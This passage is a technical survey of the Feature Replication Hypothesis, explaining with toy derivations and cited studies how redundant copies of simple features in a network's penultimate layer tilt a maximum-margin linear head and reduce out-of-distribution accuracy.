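# Feature replication in neural networks: redundant copies of one predictive feature and their effect on out-of-distribution accuracy

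## Background: features, simple shortcuts and the replication hypothesis

Feature replication occurs when many units in a trained neural network carry the same information about the input. For example, an image classifier may compute several hundred numbers for each photograph just before it gives its answer, and a large share of them may simply rise and fall with the object's colour. Such classifiers can be almost perfect on data like their training data and still fail when a colour or background no longer goes with the label. In 2022, researchers at Google Research India and the Indian Institute of Science proposed the Feature Replication Hypothesis, which attributes this weakness to an imbalance in which simple properties of the input occupy many units and complex properties occupy few.

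### Swans and bears

Suppose a network has to tell swans from bears, and every training photograph shows either a white swan or a black bear. The network can classify every photograph correctly using either colour or shape. Properties of the input such as these are called *features*. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) introduced an early version of this example, in which colour is misleading only for white polar bears. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Addepalli, Nasery et al., 2022) made it stricter, so that colour and shape agree in every training picture.

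The network processes a photograph in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A single number in a layer's output is a *unit*, or neuron. The *penultimate layer* is the last one before the output, and in ResNet-18, a common image network, it has 512 units. Write $u_1(x), \dots, u_m(x)$ for their values on a photograph $x$. The final layer, the *linear head*, multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results:

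$$\text{output}(x) = w_1 u_1(x) + w_2 u_2(x) + \dots + w_m u_m(x).$$

With two classes, one such sum is enough, with a positive output meaning bear and a negative output meaning swan. With $k$ classes, the head computes $k$ sums, each with its own weights. Because the head only computes these sums, no choice of weights can recover the animal's outline if the units together contain no information about it.

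Take a tiny penultimate layer of four units. Three of them equal the animal's colour $c$, which is +1 for black and −1 for white, and the fourth equals its shape $s$, which is +1 for a bear's outline and −1 for a swan's. The three colour units are *copies*: units in the same layer whose values track the same feature and so move together. The output is then

$$(w_1 + w_2 + w_3)\,c + w_4\,s,$$

and the bracket is the *effective weight* of colour. If all four weights are 1, no unit counts for more than any other, yet colour has an effective weight of 3 and shape an effective weight of 1. A black bear comes out at +4 and a white swan at −4, both correct. A black swan comes out at 3 − 1 = +2, which means bear.

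Where do the weights come from? Standard training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), adjusts every weight in the network, head included, to make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(\text{output}(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. This average has no term for colour or shape, so on white swans and black bears it can be close to zero for a rule that uses colour alone, a rule that uses shape alone and many mixtures of the two.

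The rules differ in accuracy under a *distribution shift*, a change between training and use in how the data arise. Suppose the new photographs show black swans and polar bears. *In-distribution accuracy*, measured on fresh pictures of white swans and black bears, stays near 100% for every rule. *Out-of-distribution accuracy*, measured on the new pictures, is 0% for the rule that uses colour alone, which is worse than guessing. Shape is the *core feature* here because it still predicts the label after the shift, and colour is the *spurious feature*. These names depend on the shift, since colour would have been the core feature if the new pictures had kept the old colours and blurred the outlines. The training photographs don't show which of the two changes is coming, and for that reason Addepalli and colleagues call this the toughest setting for out-of-distribution accuracy.

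Many authors use the looser word "shortcut" for a feature like colour here. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no single formal definition of a shortcut, and proposes one that compares two features by how the model behaves on examples where they conflict, such as a black swan.

In benchmark data, the shortcut often predicts the label less reliably than in the swans and bears example. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. According to the group sizes in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), the background matches the type of bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images. The background is misleading in the other 240, so standard training at least somewhat favors using the bird.

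### Simple and complex features

Colour seems easier than shape, and Shah and colleagues made this idea precise. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy with that feature alone. For example, if the feature's value is between 0.1 and 1 for all bears and between −1 and −0.1 for all swans, a single cut at zero separates them, so the feature needs one piece. If the classes instead alternate in five bands (swan, bear, swan, bear, swan), the feature still predicts the label perfectly, but the boundary needs four cuts. In general, a feature with $k$ alternating bands, called a "$k$-slab", needs $k-1$ pieces.

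The count of pieces is exact only for artificial data of this kind. For images, Shah and colleagues argued by analogy. They stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph of a car or truck, treating the digit as the one-piece feature and the vehicle as the slabs. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, instead measured difficulty by the smallest network that can extract the feature. Their easy feature needs one linear layer, while their hard one needs several because it involves an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. By either measure it is reasonable to call colour simple and shape complex, but for real photographs this remains a judgement.

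*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to rely on features with a simple boundary even when complex ones predict as well or better. It does not always do harm. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as a search for the rule $p$ with the lowest total cost in bits,

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule's own description, $N$ the number of training examples and $D(p)$ the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's errors cost. With few examples the short rule wins. As $N$ grows, a longer and more accurate rule pays for itself, so more data can rule out a simple shortcut. The same arithmetic can protect a network when the unreliable cue is the complicated one, such as a large bank of watermarks that it would have to memorize. Applied to the swans and bears, the formula gives a bleak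 result: colour makes no errors in training, $D$ is zero for both rules, and no quantity of further white swans and black bears would ever favour shape.

### Redundancy in the data and redundancy in the network

The word "redundancy" has two meanings in this literature. Hermann and Lampinen describe redundancy in the data when they write of two features that "redundantly predict the labels", since colour and shape are each sufficient on their own. In the toy layer, the redundancy is in the network, where three units represent the same feature, colour.

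Neither implies the other. A network trained on the swans and bears could have exactly one unit for colour and one for shape, and a network trained on data in which only colour predicts the label could use its whole penultimate layer for colour. Feature replication concerns how training on data with several sufficient features gives those features unequal numbers of units. Addepalli and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical layer of 512 units, 462 for colour and 50 for shape. They use "feature" to mean the value of a single penultimate unit, so their "replicated features" are copies in the sense above, though the wording can mislead.

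### Missing features or a bad head

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers proposed two seemingly incompatible explanations for why networks fail under shifts like this one.

On one account, the network does not use the complex feature at all. Shah and colleagues trained networks whose outputs stayed the same when they scrambled every complex feature. That result covers only outputs, but Hermann and Lampinen also examined internal activations. They rendered objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and made shape and colour agree perfectly in the training images. They then fitted a linear classifier to the frozen activations of several layers to see which features it could recover. From AlexNet, an older image network, the classifier recovered colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In two of the layers, shape was even harder to recover than before training, so training had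 partly removed a feature that predicted the label without error.

The other account is that networks learn good features but the head combines them badly. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) tested this in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*. They froze the layers below the head after standard training and fitted a new head on data that included some from the test domain. Accuracy was 10 to 15% higher than with the best existing methods, which did not have test-domain data, and usually close to that of a whole network trained with such data. A new head was much less accurate on layers that had only generic pretraining, so the useful information came from training on the task itself.

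Kirichenko and colleagues found the same thing on Waterbirds without changing the head. Their network scored 73.8% on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it scored 93.7%. A second network, trained only on images of birds against their usual backgrounds, went from 38.4% to 94%. Both came close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced backgrounds. The penultimate layer evidently already contained the features needed to recognize the birds. However, these networks had started from weights pretrained on a large image collection, which may partly explain the result.

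Differences in method explain part of the conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that Shah and colleagues tested only the network's outputs, and only on data in which the simple feature never fails. Using similar stacked images and no pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues could recover the complex feature from the penultimate layer in most conditions, even where the network's own accuracy in the worst group was 0%. The exception was when the simple feature never failed and was also far easier to learn than the complex one, as with handwritten digits and photographs of vehicles. Later, *Freeze then Train* (2022) argued that standard training learns core features well only if they are much less noisy as predictors than the spurious ones, and *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) held that a feature standard training learns badly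 continues to limit accuracy afterwards. On several benchmarks, though, the last layer does seem to be the main problem. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) attributes most of the gain from group DRO, a method that trains for the worst-performing group, to better weights in that layer.

Neither account explains why the head gives shape so little weight when shape is present in the penultimate layer. Theory suggests that the head should give it more. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent moves it towards the *maximum-margin classifier*, the one with the smallest squared weights that still puts every training point at least a fixed distance on the correct side. Given one colour unit and one shape unit of equal strength, that classifier gives them equal weight.

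### The hypothesis and its three claims

Addepalli and colleagues answered that the head does not receive one unit of each. Training copies simple features many times into the penultimate layer and complex features seldom or never, and a maximum-margin head that treats the units alike ends up giving the simple feature most of the effective weight. Complex features can then be present, as Rosenfeld and colleagues found, and still have little influence on the output, as Shah and colleagues found. The *Feature Replication Hypothesis* contains three separate claims:

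1. Copies exist: in the penultimate layer of a trained network, several units track the same feature.
2. Simple features get more copies than complex ones.
3. This inequality makes the head over-rely on simple features, and the over-reliance causes the loss of out-of-distribution accuracy.

The claims need different evidence. Finding groups of units whose activations vary together is enough to show that copies exist. Showing that simpler features get more copies requires comparing features that differ in simplicity but are otherwise alike, especially in how well they predict the label. The causal claim, that the number of copies affects accuracy under the shift, needs the most evidence. An experiment has to change the number of copies, hold the rest of the network fixed and measure the change in accuracy, because other defects produce the same symptom. For example, colour would also dominate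 the output if a single colour unit had a very large range or if the shape units were noisy.

The inequality claim is easy to confuse with a similar claim about variance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a later experiment in which small networks were trained to report an easy and a hard feature at once, so they needed both. The easy feature still accounted for most of the variance in the penultimate layer, and its dominance grew as the network learned the hard one. This is close to what the hypothesis predicts, but variance depends on both the number of units that carry a feature and how much their activations change, so a few copies with large changes in activation would give the same result.

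Addepalli and colleagues posted the preprint on 4 October 2022, with a first count of 26 colour units and 4 shape units in a small network trained on coloured digits. They published the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in May 2023 under a new title, *Feature Reconstruction From Outputs Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Both titles refer to the remedy, a penalty called the Feature Reconstruction Regularizer (FRR), which requires the penultimate units to be recoverable from the network's outputs. This penalty does not depend on the replication hypothesis. Nasery and Addepalli (2023) present it without mentioning replication in an alternative abstract for the project, *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, so a gain in accuracy from FRR is weak evidence that copies were the problem. In the slides *Towards neural networks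 robust to distributions shifts*, co-author Netrapalli calls the hypothesis "empirically grounded" and leaves open whether foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad data, suffer from simplicity bias.

The most recent test of whether shortcut errors come from the features or the head supports a joint explanation. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained matching networks on clean data and on data with a shortcut in nearly every image, then swapped layers between them. For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the shortcut raised the error on clean test images from 2.1% to 18.2%. Replacing only the head with one trained on clean data removed about two thirds of that increase. Across three datasets and four architectures, this swap removed 67% to 88% of the increase. The reverse swap, which put a head trained on the shortcut data on top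 of clean layers, produced almost none of the increase on Waterbirds and at most 17.5% of it in any setting. The head therefore causes most of the extra error, but only when the layers below it have also learned from the shortcut. Extra copies of a colour or background feature in those layers would explain this pattern, but a stronger spurious signal in each unit would explain it equally well, and Tsoy and Konstantinov did not count copies.

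## Theory of the classifier: how copies tilt a linear head

In the four-unit example, all the weights were equal by assumption. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* contains a proof, for a small artificial dataset, that the maximum-margin classifier also gives every unit the same weight. The dataset has a label $y$, equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two features that are noisy versions of the label:

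$$x_1 = y + n_1, \qquad x_2 = y + n_2,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent and uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. Let $y=+1$ stand for a bear, $x_1$ for colour and $x_2$ for shape. Both features lie between 0.5 and 1.5 for bears and between −1.5 and −0.5 for swans, so either one is enough for a perfect classifier. Neither is simpler than the other, because a single cut at zero works for both. The only asymmetry is in the penultimate layer, where colour has $d$ units and shape has one:

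$$u = (\underbrace{x_1, \dots, x_1}_{d \text{ copies}},\, x_2).$$

The proof takes this layer as given. Why training would produce such a layer is a separate problem.

### The maximum-margin head

For this layer, the maximum-margin head minimizes $\sum_i w_i^2$ subject to

$$y\,(w_1u_1 + \dots + w_{d+1}u_{d+1}) \ge 1$$

for every example the distribution can produce. Claim 3.1 of the paper is that all $d+1$ of its weights equal $2/(d+1)$. The proof has three steps.

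1. One possible example has both features at their weakest, with $y x_1 = y x_2 = 0.5$. For this example the condition becomes $\tfrac12 \sum_i w_i \ge 1$, so the weights must add up to at least 2.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2 \le (d+1)\sum_i w_i^2$. The sum of squares is therefore at least $4/(d+1)$, and it reaches this minimum only when all the weights equal $2/(d+1)$.
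3. These weights also satisfy the condition for every other example. They are positive, and $y u_i$ is never below 0.5, so the left side is at least $(d+1)\cdot\frac{2}{d+1}\cdot 0.5 = 1$.

Adding up the copies gives the effective weights

$$W_{\text{colour}} = \frac{2d}{d+1}, \qquad W_{\text{shape}} = \frac{2}{d+1},$$

which are in the ratio $d$ to 1. With one unit each, both are 1. With five copies of colour they are about 1.67 and 0.33. A finite training set will rarely include the weakest possible example, so in practice the ratio is close to $d$ but not exact.

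### Accuracy after the shift

The paper's appendix describes a test set in which the copied feature, colour, keeps its noise but no longer depends on the label, so $x_1 = n_1$. Shape is still $x_2 = y + n_2$. The paper plots the resulting errors, and a short calculation gives the exact accuracy.

Multiplying the head's output by $y$ and by the positive number $(d+1)/2$ does not change which examples are correct. An example is correct when

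$$d\,m_1 + 1 + m_2 > 0,$$

where $m_1 = y n_1$ and $m_2 = y n_2$ are again uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. Let $v = 1 + m_2$, which is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. The head makes an error when $m_1 < -v/d$, and for a given $v$ this has probability $\max(0,\ \tfrac12 - v/d)$. It remains to average over $v$.

- For $d=1$, $v$ is never below 0.5, so there are no errors.
- For $d=2$, errors occur only when $v<1$, and their probability is $\int_{0.5}^{1}\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac{v}{2}\right)dv = \tfrac{1}{16}$. Accuracy is 93.75%.
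- For $d\ge3$, $v/d$ never exceeds one half, so the maximum is always the second term. Since $v$ averages 1, the error is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac1d$ and the accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1d$.

The last column of the table gives the result of the same calculation for a harsher shift, in which colour reverses to $x_1 = -y + n_1$, as with black swans and polar bears.

| Copies of colour | Effective weights (colour, shape) | Accuracy, training distribution | Accuracy, colour unrelated to label | Accuracy, colour reversed |
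|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33, 0.67 | 100% | 93.75% | 6.25% |
| 3 | 1.50, 0.50 | 100% | 83.3% | 0% |
| 5 | 1.67, 0.33 | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.82, 0.18 | 100% | 60% | 0% |

If shape also has copies, the result depends only on the ratio of colour copies to shape copies. In the hypothetical layer with 462 colour units and 50 shape units, this ratio is 9.24, which gives an accuracy of 60.8% when colour becomes unrelated to the label.

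The losses depend on the kind of shift and on noise in the copied feature. If shape loses its link to the label and colour keeps it, accuracy is 100% for every $d$, and extra copies of colour help when shape reverses. If the shift set colour to exactly zero, the output would have the same sign as shape, and ten copies would be as accurate as one. In the fourth column of the table, every error comes from colour noise that the head multiplies by a large effective weight.

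### Copies and scale

Several copies of a unit have the same effect as one unit with a larger range. Suppose the head gives colour an effective weight $W$. Splitting $W$ evenly over $d$ copies adds $d\,(W/d)^2 = W^2/d$ to the sum of squared weights, and any other split adds more. A single unit with the value $\sqrt d\,x_1$ needs a weight of $W/\sqrt d$, which also adds $W^2/d$. The copies and the single unit therefore give the same maximum-margin classifier, and the same classifier under any penalty on squared weights. Gradient descent from zero weights also gives the same classifier at every step. For the head, 462 colour units are equivalent to one colour unit with about 21.5 times the range.

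Because of this equivalence, a theorem about scale is also relevant to copying. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a linear classifier in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Its inputs were a core feature that always equals the label, a shortcut that agrees with the label in 90% of training examples, and 298 noise coordinates. They multiplied the shortcut by $B = 10$, which by the argument above is equivalent to 100 copies of it. After training on 1,000 examples, the classifier reached 100% training accuracy but less than 40% accuracy on test data in which the shortcut disagreed with the label 90% of the time. They proved that the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when $B$ is large enough, there are enough noise coordinates, and the shortcut disagrees with the label in fewer than 10% of training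 examples.

Rescaling each unit to the same variance would distinguish many colour units from one large one, because it removes differences in range but keeps all the copies.

A weak signal can also cancel the advantage of copies. Suppose that, in the examples where both features are weakest, colour has size $a$ and shape has size $b$. The maximum-margin head then minimizes $W_{\text{colour}}^2/d + W_{\text{shape}}^2$ subject to $aW_{\text{colour}} + bW_{\text{shape}} \ge 1$, and the solution has the ratio

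$$W_{\text{colour}} : W_{\text{shape}} = d\,a : b.$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$, five copies of colour together get the same effective weight as one shape unit. Counting units is therefore a poor way to estimate effective weight unless the features have similar strength.

### Equal copying, absolute weights and whitening

Copying does no harm if every feature gets the same number of copies. With $d$ units each for colour and shape, the weight norm needed to use each feature falls by the same factor, and the head's predictions do not change.

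The result also depends on squaring the weights. With an L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values $|w_i|$, an effective weight $W$ adds $|W|$ to the penalty whether it sits on one unit or is split across fifty, so copies give no advantage. However, in the toy distribution an L1 penalty does not favour shape either, because every pair of non-negative effective weights that adds up to 2 satisfies the margin condition with the same penalty, including a head that uses colour alone. A larger range still helps under L1, because a unit with twice the range needs only half the weight, so an L1 penalty separates the effect of scale from the effect of count, which a squared penalty cannot do.

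Another way to remove the effect of $d$ is to *whiten* the layer, which means transforming it linearly so that its directions of variation are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The $d$ identical units vary along only one direction, so after whitening they contribute one colour coordinate, whatever the value of $d$. The features in the toy distribution are otherwise symmetric, so the maximum-margin head on the whitened layer gives both an effective weight of 1. This result requires exact copies. If the copies differ slightly, whitening also scales their small differences up to full variance, giving the head as many as $d-1$ extra directions that may be mostly noise.

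### Copies with independent noise

Copies that carry independent noise justify some extra weight, because averaging them gives a more accurate measurement. Suppose each colour unit equals $y + n_1 + e_i$, where the noise $n_1$ is common to all the copies and $e_i$ is specific to one of them. Let the shape unit have the same two kinds of noise. If the shared noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the private noise variance $\tau^2$, the average of the colour units has variance $\sigma^2 + \tau^2/d$, compared with $\sigma^2 + \tau^2$ for shape. To estimate the label with the lowest variance, the head should weight each measurement by the inverse of its variance, so the ratio of effective weights should be

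$$\frac{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2/d}.$$

This equals 1 when the copies are exact and $d$ when all their noise is private. For a case in between, let $e_i$ be uniform between −0.25 and 0.25, which makes $\tau^2$ a quarter of $\sigma^2$. The justified ratio is then 1.19 to 1 for five copies and never exceeds 1.25 to 1, however many copies there are. The maximum-margin head over all possible examples still gives 5 to 1 for five copies, because its weights depend on the example in which every noise term is at its worst. Most of this tilt is unwarranted even on the training distribution, although it causes no errors there.

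### Training data with exceptions

In the toy distribution, colour always predicts the label during training, but even a few exceptions change the maximum-margin solution completely. Suppose the features have no noise, so that colour and shape are exactly ±1, and the training data include a single black swan, an example whose colour disagrees with its shape. The ordinary examples require $W_{\text{shape}} + W_{\text{colour}} \ge 1$ and the black swan requires $W_{\text{shape}} - W_{\text{colour}} \ge 1$. The minimum-norm solution is $W_{\text{shape}} = 1$ and $W_{\text{colour}} = 0$, for any number of copies.

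Puli and colleagues' classifier relies on the shortcut despite a hundred or so exceptions because it can classify those exceptions correctly in training by using their particular noise values, which are useless on new data. In the data they studied, requiring every training example to have the same margin, instead of a margin of at least 1, removes the reliance on the shortcut when there are more examples than weights. Some of the loss functions they propose push training towards such uniform margins. This remedy needs exceptions to work, because if colour and shape agree in every training picture and have no noise, a head that uses colour alone also has uniform margins.

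### Gradient descent and the maximum margin

All of this would matter little if training did not lead to the maximum-margin head. Addepalli and colleagues rely here on the *implicit bias* of gradient descent, its tendency to select one particular solution among the many that fit the training data, even though nothing in the loss asks for that solution. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for linearly separable data and the logistic loss, the weights after $t$ steps are

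$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin solution and $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The result holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size. A similar theorem covers several classes with cross-entropy loss.

Once the head classifies every example correctly, the loss can still fall if the weights grow. Because the loss has an exponential tail, each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly like $e^{-\text{margin}}$ as the weights grow, so the examples with the smallest margins soon contribute almost all of the gradient. The weights become a combination of these examples alone, as in the maximum-margin solution.

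The direction of the weights converges extremely slowly to the maximum-margin direction. The distance between them falls only like $1/\log t$, while the training loss falls like $1/t$. The distance after a thousand steps halves only after about a million steps, and halves again after about $10^{12}$. Nacson et al. (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that no loss in a broad family does better with a fixed step size, though more aggressive step sizes improve the rate to $\log t/\sqrt t$ for the exponential loss. In a convolutional network that Soudry and colleagues trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the norm of the last layer's weights only doubled between epochs 50 and 4,000, while the training loss fell by a factor of more than 3,000. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, also measured very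 slow convergence in the retrained heads of standard benchmark networks.

There are also statistical reasons to stop training long before the limit. In *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) trained linear classifiers on two overlapping clusters with 10% of the labels flipped. Error on new data fell, then rose as the classifier came to fit every training label. They proved that classifiers fitting every label, including the maximum-margin one, can need exponentially more examples than gradient descent stopped at the right time. The results concern in-distribution accuracy, but they make it less plausible that a well-tuned head is close to the maximum-margin solution.

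Adam, a widely used optimizer that adapts the step size of each weight, leads to the same solution in this example. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam approaches a classifier that minimizes the largest single weight instead of the sum of squared weights. In the toy distribution, that classifier also has $d+1$ equal weights and a ratio of $d$ to 1. According to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), Adam can instead converge to the ordinary maximum-margin classifier on some datasets when it uses one example per step, which would give the same solution here. However, the trade-off between scale and count does change. When the largest weight is minimized, $d$ copies are equivalent to a single unit with $d$ times the range, compared with $\sqrt d$ times when the sum of squares is minimized.

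### The first gradient step

The slow convergence doesn't rescue the shape feature, because the tilt is already there after one step. The slope of the logistic loss at an output of zero is −1/2. Starting from zero weights with step size $\eta$, the first step of gradient descent gives

$$w = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\text{average of } y\,u.$$

In the toy distribution, $yx_1$ and $yx_2$ both average 1, so every unit receives the weight $\eta/2$. Colour therefore has an effective weight of $d\eta/2$, and shape has $\eta/2$. The ratio is $d$ to 1 from the start, so the accuracies in the table already apply.

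Between the first step and the limit, the ratio is somewhat lower. Since colour already has more weight, examples with weak colour tend to have the largest remaining loss, and they push up the weight of shape. For five copies and small steps, numerical integration gives a minimum ratio of about 3.9, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 76% when colour becomes unrelated to the label. The ratio then climbs back towards 5 at the logarithmic pace.

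A penalty on squared weights, or *weight decay*, has similar extremes. A very strong penalty gives weights proportional to those of the first gradient step, and a vanishing one gives the maximum-margin head. Both have a ratio of $d$ to 1 here. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) connects early stopping to such penalties for a wide class of problems. It proves that the path of gradient descent from zero weights and the path of squared-penalty solutions differ in direction by at most 45 degrees. That bound is too loose to establish the tilt by itself, because with five copies, the head with a ratio of 5 to 1 and the head with equal effective weights are only about 42 degrees apart.

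For features of different strength, the first step of gradient descent gives a weight ratio of $d$ times the average of $yx_1$ to the average of $yx_2$, whereas the limit depends on the weakest examples. The two differ most when the training data contain exceptions. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) examines two features without noise, a core feature that is always right and a spurious one that is right in a fraction $p$ of the training examples. The maximum-margin classifier gives the spurious feature no weight whenever $p<1$. Gradient descent stopped after any finite time still gives it some weight, and its share may shrink as slowly as $1/\ln t$.

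Adding copies to this setting is straightforward if the loss is $e^{-\text{margin}}$, which has the same tail as the logistic loss. The first step gives the spurious feature $d(2p-1)$ times the effective weight of the core feature. With $p=0.95$ and five copies the ratio is 4.5 to 1, and every black swan comes out as a bear. As training continues, the spurious effective weight levels off at

$$\tfrac12 \ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx 1.47,$$

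a value that does not depend on $d$, while the core weight keeps growing like $\ln t$. Black swans become correct once the core weight passes about 1.47. In this setting, copies make the spurious weight rise faster at the beginning but do not raise its final value. The permanent tilt of Claim 3.1 requires a spurious feature that never fails in training or, as in Puli and colleagues' example, some other way to fit the exceptions.

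### Squared loss

Changing the loss can remove the effect of copies on the trained head, but the head can still rely on a shortcut. If the head is trained to convergence with squared loss on the toy distribution, colour and shape each get an effective weight of 0.48 for every $d$. The first gradient step again favours the copied feature by $d$ to 1, but this tilt decays exponentially as training continues.

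Even so, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) found in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that linear networks trained with squared loss rely on shortcuts when most of the training examples contain them. In their analysis, a feature's final weight grows with the share of the data in its cluster, provided the examples within each cluster vary. They also considered penalizing large outputs, which prevents the margins from growing. As the penalty increases, the decision boundary under logistic loss approaches the one under squared loss, which still relies on the shortcut. They conclude that maximum-margin bias is not the only cause of shortcut learning, though the mechanism they describe does not involve copies.

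Addepalli and colleagues prove that their remedy, the FRR penalty, also restores equal effective weights in the toy distribution. These calculations all assume a fixed number of copies, but in ordinary training the layers below the head change along with it. Soudry and colleagues' theorem applies to the head only once the penultimate layer has stopped changing and separates the classes linearly.

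## Theory of training: why units become copies, and why simple features get more of them

In the toy layer, colour had $d$ units and shape had one by assumption. To explain such a layer, a theory has to follow the weights below the head while training changes them, which is much harder than analysing a head on a fixed layer. Most exact results therefore concern a network with a single hidden layer,

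$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} a_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k\cdot x + b_k), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(v)=\max(0,v).$$

The hidden layer is then also the penultimate layer, and the $a_k$ are the weights of the head. Leaving the biases aside, two units are copies whenever their input weights point in the same direction, because for any $\alpha>0$

$$a_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha\,w\cdot x) + a_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x) = (\alpha a_1 + a_2)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x).$$

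A wide network whose units share a few directions computes the same function as a much narrower one. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, use *condensation* to mean the process by which a layer's units come to share directions during training. Condensation is a stricter kind of redundancy than clones, which are random groups of units, each group carrying what the whole layer carries. A layer can have clones even if no two of its units point the same way.

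### Early alignment from small weights

Take squared loss and a single number $x$ as input. The direction of a unit's weight and bias is then an angle $\theta_k$, and their combined size is $r_k=\sqrt{w_k^2+b_k^2}$. Let $z_i = y_i - f(x_i)$ be the remaining error on example $i$. The function

$$g(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i\cos\theta + \sin\theta)$$

measures how strongly a unit with direction $\theta$ correlates with that error. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, derive the motion of each unit under gradient descent with very small steps. Up to a change of sign convention, and without weight decay, their equations are

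$$\frac{da_k}{dt} = 2r_k\,g(\theta_k), \qquad \frac{dr_k}{dt} = 2a_k\,g(\theta_k), \qquad \frac{d\theta_k}{dt} = 2\,\frac{a_k}{r_k}\,g'(\theta_k).$$

A unit with a positive head weight turns towards higher $g$, to a direction that correlates with the error, and a unit with a negative head weight turns towards lower $g$.

When the starting weights are small enough, units turn to their final directions before they grow. Suppose every unit starts with $|a_k| = r_k = \varepsilon$. The equations keep $|a_k|$ and $r_k$ equal, so the ratio $a_k/r_k$ is always +1 or −1, and the speed of turning does not depend on $\varepsilon$. The size of a unit grows exponentially, so it takes a time proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ to have a visible effect on the output. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, every unit reaches a peak or a trough of $g$ before any unit has grown. During this time the output is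 close to zero, so the error is close to the label, and hundreds of units turn towards the same few peaks or troughs of the same $g$. No term in the equations pushes a unit away from a direction that other units occupy until those units are large enough to reduce the error.

Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, made this argument precise for classification. With many inputs, the direction of a unit changes approximately as

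$$\frac{d}{dt}\frac{w_k}{\|w_k\|} \approx \mathrm{sign}(a_k)\,\Big(\text{the part of } \sum_{i\,:\,w_k\cdot x_i>0} y_i x_i \text{ perpendicular to } w_k\Big).$$

The sum covers only the examples on which the unit is active. Maennel et al. argued in 2018 that the units converge to finitely many directions as the starting weights approach zero, but did not bound how long this takes. Min and colleagues bounded this time for data in which any two examples of the same class are positively correlated and any two of different classes are negatively correlated. If $\mu$ is the smallest absolute value of these correlations, then after a time of order $\log n/\sqrt\mu$ every unit is active on all the examples of one class and none of the other, or on no examples at all. As training continues, the stable rank of the input weights, a measure of how many directions account for their magnitude, ends at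 no more than 2, even if the layer has thousands of units. The proof requires starting weights that are exponentially small in the number of examples, far smaller than those used in practice, but an experiment on handwritten digits showed the same alignment with weights that were merely small.

The groups change during training. In an example from the overview by Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 100 units with starting weights of about 0.0001 learned a curve made of four ReLU pieces. The active units first gathered in a few directions, and the number of directions rose as training went on. A likely explanation, based on the equations, is that once the first groups have grown, they correct part of the error, the peaks of $g$ shift, and some units turn towards new peaks.

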